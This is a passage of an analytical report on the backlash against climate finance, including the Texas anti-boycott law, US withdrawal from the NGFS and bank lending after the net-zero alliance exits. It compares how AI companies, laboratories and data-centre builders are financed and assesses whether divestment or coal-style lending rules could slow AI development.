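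BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the suit, arguing in May 2026 that the chain from their investments to household electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties" (quoted in Perera, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*). They got the case narrowed in November, but the judge kept the claims that Iowa and Nebraska had brought on behalf of residents who buy electricity (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

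The suit's outcome may now depend more on voters than on the judge. Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in five states that month, and Koenig (2026) notes in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* that this could doom the suit. Three of the five states (Texas, Iowa and Kansas) are plaintiffs, and Texas leads the case.

Both sides have to argue against their usual view of climate investing. To win, the states must show that it reduced coal output. BlackRock and State Street, which once advertised their climate work, have a stronger defense if that work had no effect.

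### The Texas boycott law

Texas passed Senate Bill 13 in 2021. The law requires six state funds, including the teachers' pension fund, to sell their holdings in financial companies that boycott energy companies. It also requires suppliers with ten or more employees to promise not to boycott fossil fuel companies during any public contract worth more than $100,000.

The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, decides which financial companies are boycotters. He can ask a company to confirm in writing that it isn't one. If it doesn't reply within 60 days, it counts as a boycotter, and he can still list a company that does reply. After a further warning and 90 days, state funds generally have to sell their holdings in a listed company, unless selling would probably lose them money or pull their returns away from their benchmark. The list grew to more than a dozen companies and about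 332 investment funds, according to *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice* (Wilson, 2026), and state funds sold billions of dollars of holdings.

The legal dispute is mostly about what counts as a boycott. The law covers refusing to deal with a fossil fuel company, or "taking any action" meant to penalise one, unless the action has an ordinary business purpose. In February 2026, Judge Alan Albright of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas struck the law down in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026). He held that "any action" could include a speech about climate risk or a protest march, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects both. He also found the law too vague to obey, since the comptroller had listed companies that gave ordinary business reasons for their decisions and hadn't explained why he disbelieved them.

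In May the Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce the law while the case, *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), continues. The court gave no reasons, but one of the three judges, James Ho, wrote separately that the law "is about spending, not speech". He argued that Texas may refuse to invest with funds that discriminate against oil companies, just as the federal government may refuse money to colleges that discriminate, and that the funds remain free to criticise oil.

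Ho's argument is persuasive for a fund that refuses to buy oil shares, but it fits less well with how Texas applied the law. The comptroller said publicly that companies could get off the list by quitting associations that promote sustainable investing, and joining an association is closer to speech than to spending. An appeals court could still uphold the law by reading it more narrowly than the comptroller did. Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy Anti-Boycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026) suggests that Albright may have given too little weight to the law's legitimate uses against plain refusals to do business.

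Texas was enforcing its fossil fuel "boycotter" law again by early June, Pierog (2026) reported in *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action*. At a hearing on 5 November, the appeals judges pressed the state to defend the law and remarked that there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in it, according to Brewer (2026) in *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law*. The law remains in force until they rule. Similar measures in other states have had mixed results. In 2024 a federal court blocked Missouri's rules on ESG disclosure by brokers, and in April 2026 Oklahoma's highest court struck down that state's version of the boycott law as it applied to the public employees' pension fund.

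Texas removed BlackRock from the list in June 2025, after the company left two climate groups. BlackRock had long been a large investor in Texas oil and gas, so the removal shows that Texas wanted it to leave those groups. BlackRock has since courted the state's leaders. Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*, describes its investments in Texan data centres and the gas-fired plants that power them. In May 2026 its chief executive, Larry Fink, appeared with the governor to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 electricians and other electrical workers.

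### What the law cost Texan borrowers

When a Texas city or school district borrows, it usually needs a bank to underwrite the bond. Banks compete for this work on interest rates. Suppose three banks offer to sell a city's $100 million bond at 3.00%, 3.05% and 3.12%. If an anti-boycott law excludes the bank offering 3.00%, the city pays 3.05%, or $50,000 more a year.

Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov measured this effect in *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2022). Five of the largest underwriters, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, left the Texan market after Senate Bill 13 and a similar law protecting the gun industry took effect in September 2021. Garrett and Ivanov compared borrowers that had relied on those banks with borrowers that hadn't. They estimated that Texan public bodies would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on the $32 billion they borrowed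 in the first eight months.

That is between 0.9% and 1.7% of the amount borrowed. If the bonds ran for ten years on average, the cities and schools that borrowed the money paid about 9 to 17 basis points extra a year, roughly the same premium that new high-emission borrowers seem to have paid after the ECB's climate stress test.

The estimate doesn't separate the energy law's effect from the gun law's. Several of the banks had restricted their business with gun makers, so the gun law alone may have driven them out. Eight months is also a short period, and the cost should fall as other underwriters expand or the banks return. ESG Post's *Texas judge rules fossil fuel boycott ban unconstitutional* quotes David Levine, president of the business group that sued Texas, as claiming that Senate Bill 13 cost Texans "hundreds of millions of dollars". He may have had this study in mind, so his claim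 isn't independent confirmation.

Texas ran into the same problem as the divestment campaign. An investor or government that refuses to deal with part of a market has fewer partners to choose from and may get worse terms. The law exempted pension funds from sales that would lose them money, which suggests that the legislators knew this. It made no similar exception for cities that needed an underwriter and faced higher interest rates.

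### US withdrawal from the NGFS

Four US bodies left the central banks' climate network within about a month. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced its withdrawal on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Treasury's insurance office followed later in January. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, left in February.

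All three banking agencies said the network's work had gone beyond their legal mandate. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, cited the network's growing interest in biodiversity and other risks related to nature. OCC officials told GAO that the new administration had also brought new priorities. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) said that leaving was part of carrying out Trump's orders on energy and international environmental agreements, and that the network's initiatives conflicted with his aims for growth and jobs.

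The mandate argument has some basis, because the network promotes investment in low-carbon projects, which US bank supervisors have no mandate to do. But the agencies could already ignore anything outside their mandate. The OCC had declined to answer a survey on nature-related risks, and FDIC staff had asked the network to make clear in a report that US banking agencies had no mandate to promote a low-carbon economy. According to GAO, membership required only staff time, mostly in online meetings. Changed priorities explain the withdrawals better than a legal conflict that forced the agencies to leave.

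Leaving the network changed very little by itself, since the agencies had adopted none of its recommendations. They made a bigger change in October 2025, when they withdrew the climate-risk guidance they had issued two years earlier for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. They called the guidance unnecessary and a distraction from other risks, and did not ask for public comment before withdrawing it.

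The Federal Reserve had also used the network's scenarios in 2023 for a pilot exercise with six large banks. The FDIC and the OCC considered similar exercises but never ran any. US banks therefore lost the prospect of tougher supervision more than any existing supervision.

### The critics' case

Much of the backlash was partisan, but its arguments deserve an answer. One is that asset managers make climate decisions without asking the people whose money they manage. A teacher whose pension fund owns shares through BlackRock has probably never told anyone how to vote on coal. If oil companies make up 4% of the market and return 50 percentage points more than everything else in a good year for oil, a fund that excludes them falls about 2 points behind. In a bad decade for oil, that fund comes out ahead, but critics can reasonably say the teacher should choose whether to take that bet.

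Defenders reply that transition risk is a financial risk, and that a manager who ignores it also fails the client. This is a good defence of weighing climate risk in each investment, but a weaker defence of committing to net zero by 2050, because a manager makes that commitment before knowing whether it will pay. Some clients want climate goals, so letting clients direct their own votes, as Vanguard has promised for many of its funds, answers the objection better than banning those goals would.

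The energy supply argument is that refusing to finance coal and oil doesn't reduce demand for them. If a campaign closes power stations faster than anything replaces them, electricity gets more expensive, and poorer households notice first. The best study of exit policies attributes power station closures to them, so advocates can't dismiss this argument by saying the policies have no effect. Their better answer is that the price of coal power leaves out the damage from its emissions. Most economists would correct that with a carbon tax, whose revenue a government can return to households.

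Critics also object that bankers and fund managers were making energy policy without being elected. They ask why a few dozen banks should agree to impose something close to a ban on new coal mines when a legislature has declined to pass one. A representative of US community banks told GAO of a similar concern about the NGFS, noting that the agencies' guidance resembled one of the network's supposedly non-binding recommendations. The agencies denied that the network had influenced them.

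This objection is strongest against coordinated action and hardly applies to a single bank that thinks coal is a bad business. It also applies to the backlash. Texas used public money to change how private companies invest far beyond its borders, although its legislators, unlike the banks, answer to voters. Many campaigners would concede that elected governments should make these decisions, but they turned to finance because governments had done so little.

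### Lending after the exits

If the alliances were restraining their members, then members should have lent less to heavy emitters than other banks did, and banks that left should have started lending more. The first prediction did not hold for the NZBA in the euro area, where Sastry and colleagues found no difference between members' and other banks' lending to the sectors members had targeted. But most of the banks that quit before the summer of 2025 were American, Canadian or Japanese. The alliance may have restrained their lending more, though no evidence suggests that it did.

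Data on lending after the exits so far consist mainly of annual totals. According to Banking on Climate Chaos, fossil fuel finance at the 65 largest banks rose by $116 billion in 2024 and by another $63 billion in 2025. Almost two thirds of the two-year increase came in 2024, when nearly all the departing banks were still members until December. Leaving the alliance can't have caused that part, although banks may already have been responding to the political pressure.

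Finance for companies that are expanding fossil fuels, by contrast, rose by $46 billion in 2024 and by $108 billion in 2025, after the exits. The larger rise in 2025 could mean that the alliance had been holding banks back, but it could also reflect high demand for gas and a president who favoured drilling. A single exporter, Venture Global, could account for up to a quarter of the 2025 increase.

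A convincing study would compare lending to the same company in the same year by banks that left early and banks that stayed. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of leaving from the effect of the change of government in Washington, because many of the banks that left early were American and many that stayed were European.

The way the banks left also suggests that membership had mattered little to them. Several said on leaving that they would keep their own climate targets, which was easy to say, and the banks faced no penalty for quitting. Wells Fargo went further in February 2025 by dropping its targets for financed emissions, including net zero by 2050. Reversing course would have been expensive for a bank that had rebuilt its lending around the pledge.

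The backlash did change behaviour in other ways. BlackRock's own reports show that it supported about 47% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in 2021 but only about 4% in 2024. BlackRock said the proposals had become more prescriptive and less useful to shareholders, which may be partly true. But such a steep fall is hard to explain without the political pressure, and most of it came before BlackRock left the asset managers' alliance.

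Coal companies may have gained more from the pressure on individual banks to drop their coal policies than from the end of the alliances. U.S. Bancorp dropped its coal restrictions while West Virginia was drawing up its list, and Bank of America gave up its ban on financing new thermal coal mines in late 2023, a year before it left the NZBA. Green and Vallee found that specific bans on coal reduced borrowing, while broader climate pledges made no clear difference. If they are right, a state treasurer who gets one large bank to withdraw its coal policy helps the industry more than the closure of the whole alliance did.

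## How AI is financed compared with coal and oil

Coal companies were vulnerable to bank refusals because they needed very large loans, earned too little to do without them and found few replacement lenders. Some AI companies are similarly vulnerable, while others are much less so. Microsoft still pays for its data centres with cash from its own business, while OpenAI spends about $2 for every $1 it earns. Other companies borrow heavily to build data centres that they rent out.

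### Technology groups with their own cash

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Most of that money goes on data centres and the chips inside them. Until this year, the companies could pay for such projects from the cash their businesses generated, with a great deal left over.

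That surplus has disappeared, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026), which adds up the accounts of these four companies and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion in cash, enough to cover about 97% of the spending. In the same months of 2025, they generated $143.5 billion more than they spent.

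The gap was wider in the third quarter. Amazon had the largest shortfall, $33.5 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that Meta was short by $2.1 billion, and only Microsoft had money left.

| | Planned spending, 2026 | Spending, third quarter | Share covered by the company's own cash flow |
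|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | 56% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | 82% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $39.4 billion | 147% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | 94% |
| All four | $720–740 billion | $201.5 billion | 87% |

(The quarterly figures leave out finance leases, long rentals that work much like buying on credit. They would add roughly $9 billion.)

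In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back no shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It raised $41 billion, although its spending exceeded its cash flow by only $9 billion. It ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports. If every bond buyer had refused, those reserves could have covered a shortfall of that size every quarter for about seven years. The shortfall will probably grow, though, because Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027 and has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

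Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in US dollars since 2017, and Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion from new shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts bond sales by the four companies and Oracle at $218 billion in the first nine months of the year. This figure comes from a single news site, but if it is about right, the five borrowed more than three times what they needed to cover their capital projects, dividends and share buybacks.

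The five companies have also freed $68 billion by cutting their share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Few coal companies had anything comparable to cut.

The technology groups will need outside money for some time. Bank of America, cited by LaC News24, estimates that the biggest data-centre operators could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, with their own cash covering 86% and leaving them about $163 billion short. The rating agency S&P expects six large groups, including Oracle and SpaceX, to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, and their cash flow to recover only by 2029. But most of this spending is for growth, so a technology group that couldn't borrow would have to build more slowly, whereas a coal company that can't refinance its debts may go bankrupt.

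### Laboratories that depend on investors

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares. Customers therefore covered slightly less than half of its costs. If losses continued at that rate, OpenAI would need about $44 billion a year from investors, and more if it also had to pay for its own data centres.

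OpenAI has so far raised most of its funding by selling shares privately. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, which seem to have made up about 90% of the round.

By November OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. Unnamed people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but then lowered its target to $15–20 billion at $1.25 trillion. They said it had received $11 billion by 6 November. CNBC's unnamed sources put the whole round at $15 billion, which would cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI is now expected to list on the stock market in 2027.

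Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is in a much stronger position. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of the year. Its reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is misleading, because $94.3 billion of that came mainly from notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value along with Anthropic, and accounting rules treat that gain as a loss.

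In November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Demand was so strong that Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million at $83. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together with its June reserves, the two sales would give Anthropic roughly $237 billion.

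Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so the next year's payments would use up all of its revenue. Its reserves could cover three years of such payments. But if it paid the full amount in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Anthropic can do without new investors for now, but only if its revenue keeps growing fast.

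Both laboratories have raised far more from shares and notes that convert into shares than from ordinary bank loans. Much of the money comes from their suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it computing power and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon has invested $8 billion through convertible notes and provides a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic, in turn, has agreed to spend about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next seven to ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*.

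A supplier has reasons to invest that a pension fund lacks. If Google invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory that spends it all on Google's cloud, Google earns part of the money back as profit and still owns the shares. At the cloud business's third-quarter margin of about 36%, that profit would be about $3.6 billion, though it may be lower because large customers probably negotiate discounts. Google can therefore accept a share price that other investors would find too high.

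### Data-centre builders that borrow

Companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale buy chips or build data centres and rent out the capacity. Such a company pays for nearly everything before its tenant pays any rent, so it has to raise most of the money from outside. Typically it signs a tenant first, then borrows against the promised rent. Lenders care whether the tenant will still be paying in five or ten years, and they may ask a stronger company to guarantee the debt.

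In one such deal, a separate company was set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors count about $35 billion of debt in the deal, of which the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would have to repay most of the debt, so the lenders are relying mainly on an established company with other customers. This makes the loan safer and probably cheaper.

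Technology groups use similar arrangements. Meta owns a 20% share of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. It is contributing about $8 billion, and other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

Private credit seems to be more important for AI than it was for coal. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. SpaceX is partly a laboratory, since it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and partly a builder that rents computing power to Anthropic. According to the *Financial Times* figures, it planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than three times what it raised in its record stock-market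 listing in June.

Few of these private deals are disclosed in detail, so their total is uncertain. If Reuters' count of more than $500 billion in AI-related debt this year and the $218 billion figure for the five technology groups are both roughly right, about half of the debt belongs to other borrowers, including the builders.

Builders are the AI companies most like coal companies, because they own expensive equipment and need loans to pay for it. Lenders already demand very high yields on some of this debt, such as about 17.5% on CoreWeave's unsecured borrowing. But a coal company's lenders worried that demand for coal would be too low in 2040, whereas a builder's lenders worry about whether one or two tenants can pay.

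### Why a higher price matters less for chips

A company that buys an asset has to recover the purchase price over the asset's life and also pay its financiers their return. If it does this in equal yearly amounts, the formula is:

yearly charge = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the life of the asset in years. AI chips last roughly 5 years and a coal-fired power station about 40. For a purchase price of 100, raising the cost of capital from 8% to 9% has these effects:

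| | Yearly charge at 8% | Yearly charge at 9% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 5 years | 25.05 | 25.71 | 2.6% |
| Coal plant, 40 years | 8.39 | 9.30 | 10.9% |

For every 100 spent on chips, the annual bill is 25.05, of which 20 recovers the purchase price and only about 5 is the financiers' return. For every 100 spent on a coal plant, the owner recovers just 2.5 of the price each year and pays the financiers almost 6, so a higher cost of capital adds proportionally much more to the coal plant's bill.

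Data centres also contain parts that last much longer than chips. Alphabet said that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, the same rise in the cost of capital increases the combined yearly charge for equipment and data centres by about 4%. A power plant built to supply the site would be as sensitive to the cost of capital as any other power plant.

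A large enough increase in the cost of capital hurts even the owner of short-lived chips. A builder that bought chips for 100 and rented them out for 28 a year would clear about 3 a year if its capital cost 8%. At 17.5%, its yearly capital charge would rise by 26%, to 31.6, and it would lose money. CoreWeave doesn't pay 17.5% on all its capital, but a builder that did would stop buying chips.

A boycott also matters less when investors expect high returns. If they expect an AI project to earn a 25% return within a year, it is worth building at any cost of capital below 25%. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. A boycott that raised the cost of capital by one percentage point would hardly matter to investors who expected such growth to continue.

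Many investors have become less confident. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October results, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 13%. Yet the companies barely changed their plans. Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, while Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late. Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend substantially more in 2027. A few weeks is too short to judge the effect on projects that take years to plan, but the forecasts suggest that a lower share price alone won't quickly stop a company with this much cash from spending.

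### When investors refuse

The price of capital may hardly matter to an AI lab that could not survive without capital. If OpenAI raises $15 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, its new investors get about 1.1% of the company. At $1.25 trillion they get 1.2%, a difference the existing owners would hardly notice. But if nobody provided the money and OpenAI had no reserves, it would have to cut its costs by about half to live on its revenue.

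Cash reserves delay the effect of a refusal to invest. If OpenAI received all of the $122 billion from March in cash, it could cover losses at the third-quarter rate for almost three years. Anthropic could last longer. Investors would therefore have to refuse funding for years to stop either company, unless they refused just when a large payment was due. They have the most influence when a laboratory is selling new shares, because afterwards they can only sell those shares to one another.

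The short life of chips makes it harder for an AI laboratory to wait out a refusal of funding. A finished coal plant can run for decades, although its owner may need to refinance the debt. A company whose chips last five years must replace about a fifth of them every year to maintain its computing power, and its competitors will probably be buying faster ones. A laboratory that couldn't raise money would fall behind fairly soon.

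That wouldn't necessarily slow AI as a whole. Laboratories rent much of their computing power. If OpenAI could no longer pay for a data centre, the owner would look for another tenant. Anthropic or Google might take it over, much as the buyers of polluting plants kept them running after the original owners came under pressure. Companies would build fewer new data centres only if other laboratories also lacked the money, or if lenders lost confidence in tenants in general.

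### Who could take the financiers' place

AI laboratories get their money from fewer sources than coal companies did. Three companies provided most of OpenAI's March funding round, whereas dozens of banks lent to coal companies. A handful of refusals could in principle do more damage to a laboratory than to a coal company, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the least likely companies to refuse, because they sell the laboratories chips and computing power.

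Technology groups have many more potential financiers. They can sell bonds and shares to investors worldwide, and banks mainly help with the sale. If one bank declined to help with a $25 billion bond, another would do it for the fee. Builders fall in between, because their loans are large and complicated, which limits the number of lenders, but investment funds and chipmakers have been willing to step in.

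AI companies can raise foreign money, much as oil companies can. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest round, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* cites a CNBC report, also based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI might get additional computing capacity from the Emirates as part of the deal. The Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February. In China, the laboratory DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October. Western lenders would have little influence over that money, just as they have little over Chinese coal.

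The table below applies the four conditions to each industry. The entries for AI are more speculative than those for coal, because financiers have pulled back from AI only out of concern for their returns, and only for a few months.

| | Have financiers withdrawn? | Can others replace them? | Does the company need outside money? | Does it build or produce less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many large banks did, though some have since relaxed their rules | Only partly | Yes, because profits are small and debts large | Borrowing fell, and some power stations probably closed early |
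| Oil and gas | Few have, and large banks' fossil fuel finance is back at its 2021 level | Easily, through bonds, foreign banks and state owners | Less when fuel prices are high | Little sign of it |
| Technology groups | Some shareholders sold in October 2026, but bond buyers kept lending | Easily | Only partly, since their own cash covered 87% of third-quarter spending | No sign of it so far |
| Laboratories | OpenAI reportedly halved its fundraising target, while Anthropic sold more shares than planned | Probably, by suppliers and Gulf investors | OpenAI does, but Anthropic has large reserves | A long refusal could stop OpenAI, but rivals could rent its computing power |
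| Data-centre builders | Some lenders now demand very high interest | Partly, by investment funds and companies that guarantee the debt | Yes, for almost every new site | New building would slow, while finished sites would keep running |

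## What the climate tools could do if applied to AI

People who want to slow AI have mostly asked governments to do it, and investors who criticise AI companies mostly want to avoid losing money. Few seem to have proposed withholding capital to slow the technology, so there are no results to report. The climate tools therefore have to be judged by whether AI companies meet the conditions under which those tools worked on coal.

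### Who has proposed restraint through finance

The most prominent calls to slow AI in 2026 came from inside the industry. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five rules for a law, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes:

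- companies would assess the risks of a model before releasing it and before training or using it internally;
- public agencies or licensed outsiders would test it;
- outside evaluators would get the same access as a company's employees;
- companies would wait 60–90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones;
- the government could block training or use when a model's capabilities outran its safeguards.

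None of these rules gives investors or lenders a role.

The investor campaigns have other aims. In October, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder activist group in Washington, asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's stock-market listing. That is about the closest anyone has come to asking banks to refuse an AI company. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, the group describes its work as a response to investment risks, such as heavy spending, weak profits and poor governance. In November it filed shareholder proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose what they earn from AI.

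Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* counts at least 182 pension funds invested in companies that develop high-risk AI. The report focuses on military use, so a laboratory could presumably meet its objections by giving up military work while still developing AI as fast as before.

Academics have begun to ask what else investors could do. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on 60 interviews and on roundtables with 62 institutional investors, and found that the AI governance field pays little attention to investors. Most participants worked in teams that vote shares and talk to listed companies, so they were unlikely to start from the idea of withholding capital. *Financing Our Final Hour*, a book chapter on divestment and extreme global risk, opens with the students who occupied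 a Swarthmore College building for 32 days in 2015 over fossil fuel shares. In online debates, some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to copy that campaign. Others reply that a company with eager investors will raise the money elsewhere, so withholding a dollar reduces its funding by much less than a dollar.

Central banks have also warned about AI debt, but their aim is to protect the financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". On the same day, the Bank announced plans to cut British lenders' capital requirements. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* says this would free about £100 billion for lending.

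### Selling AI shares

The share-sale formula can also model AI, with new values for the targeted firms' share of the market, their volatility and their correlation with other shares. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) notes that AI stocks make up a growing share of US indices. The size of that share depends on which companies count as AI stocks, since Amazon, for example, sells groceries as well as computing power. The values below are illustrative assumptions. As in the fossil fuel example, the market has a premium of 6% and a volatility of 16%.

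| Targeted firms | Share of market | Volatility | Correlation | Rise if 2% of money leaves | If 20% leaves | If 50% leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology groups, chipmakers, laboratories and builders | 35% | 25% | 0.8 | 3.8 basis points | 46 | 185 |
| A wider group with riskier shares | 40% | 30% | 0.7 | 8.8 basis points | 108 | 430 |
| Laboratories and builders only | 4% | 60% | 0.5 | 5.2 basis points | 63 | 253 |

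For the first group, the calculation when 2% of the money leaves is:

(0.02/0.98) × 2.34 × 0.35 × 0.0625 × 0.36 ≈ 0.00038, or 3.8 basis points

These effects are roughly three to six times the 1.4 basis points for fossil fuel shares. The broad groups are so large that the remaining investors already own a lot of AI shares and want a bigger discount to buy more. The laboratories and builders are a small group, but their shares are very volatile, so investors want a bigger discount for those too.

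A small boycott does almost nothing. If 2% of the money leaves, the cost of equity rises by less than 10 basis points under all three sets of assumptions. Even if all of a company's capital became that much more expensive, the yearly charge for chips that last five years would rise by less than 0.3%. The results for a mass boycott are much less reliable. The increase in the cost of equity ranges from under two percentage points to more than four, and in the two broad cases the remaining investors would have to put 70–80% of their portfolios into AI.

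A mass boycott of the broad group is also unlikely because the sellers would risk earning far less than the market. Suppose AI shares are 35% of the market and return 20% in a year when everything else returns 5%. The market returns about 10%, and a fund without AI shares earns half that. A college that sold its oil shares gave up a much smaller part of the market. A fund could exclude only the laboratories and builders at little cost, but it would still own Amazon and Alphabet, which finance them.

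Investors have more influence when a company sells new shares, and Anthropic's November listing gave some indication of how much. *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) describes investors pressing for a valuation below $1.5 trillion, partly because they knew the company needed capital. Two weeks later, buyers had ordered many times the shares on offer, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). If orders are five times the shares available, investors behind 80% of the orders can withdraw and the company still sells every share at the same price.

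Fossil fuel campaigners also hoped that stigma would lead to laws. American voters have turned against parts of the AI industry without a large divestment campaign. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Voters in many states also backed limits on data centres. A university that sold its AI shares now would be joining an existing public argument, so the sale might have less political effect than the early fossil fuel pledges did.

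Investors who keep their shares and vote them may not have much influence. SOC Investment Group complains that technology executives protect themselves with super-voting shares. If founders own 15% of a company and their shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, they control 64% of the votes. An asset manager as big as BlackRock could instead threaten to sell its Alphabet shares unless the company slowed its most advanced research. But Vanguard promised not to make such threats when it settled the Texas coal case.

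### A lending rule as precise as a coal policy

The coal policies that seem to have worked named an activity, set a threshold and listed the exceptions. A bank could write an AI policy in the same form:

| | Coal policies | A hypothetical AI policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | No finance for new coal mines or power stations | No finance for new data centres that train the most capable models | The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions |
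| Threshold | No finance for companies with more than 50% of revenue from thermal coal | No finance for companies with more than 50% of revenue from AI | Large technology groups don't publish the figure |
| Exceptions | Customers with a credible plan to leave coal | Developers that accept outside tests and evaluators | Few banks can judge whether the tests are any good |

AI training is harder to single out in a loan contract than coal mining. A company might build a data centre to serve chatbot users and later rent it to a laboratory for training. A bank could ban large training runs in the loan contract, but it would need the tenant's records to check compliance. A limit on a site's electricity supply would be much easier to check, but it would also block data centres that only run existing models, including those that serve hospitals or drug researchers.

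A revenue threshold fails for a different reason. None of the technology companies leading data-centre construction has disclosed its revenue from AI products, according to SOC Investment Group. SOC wants the figure so that investors can judge whether the spending pays off, but a lender would also need it to apply the threshold. Even with full disclosure, a 50% threshold would probably exempt Alphabet, which earns much of its money from advertising, just as the coal threshold exempts diversified power companies. It would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but they raise most of their money by selling shares rather than borrowing.

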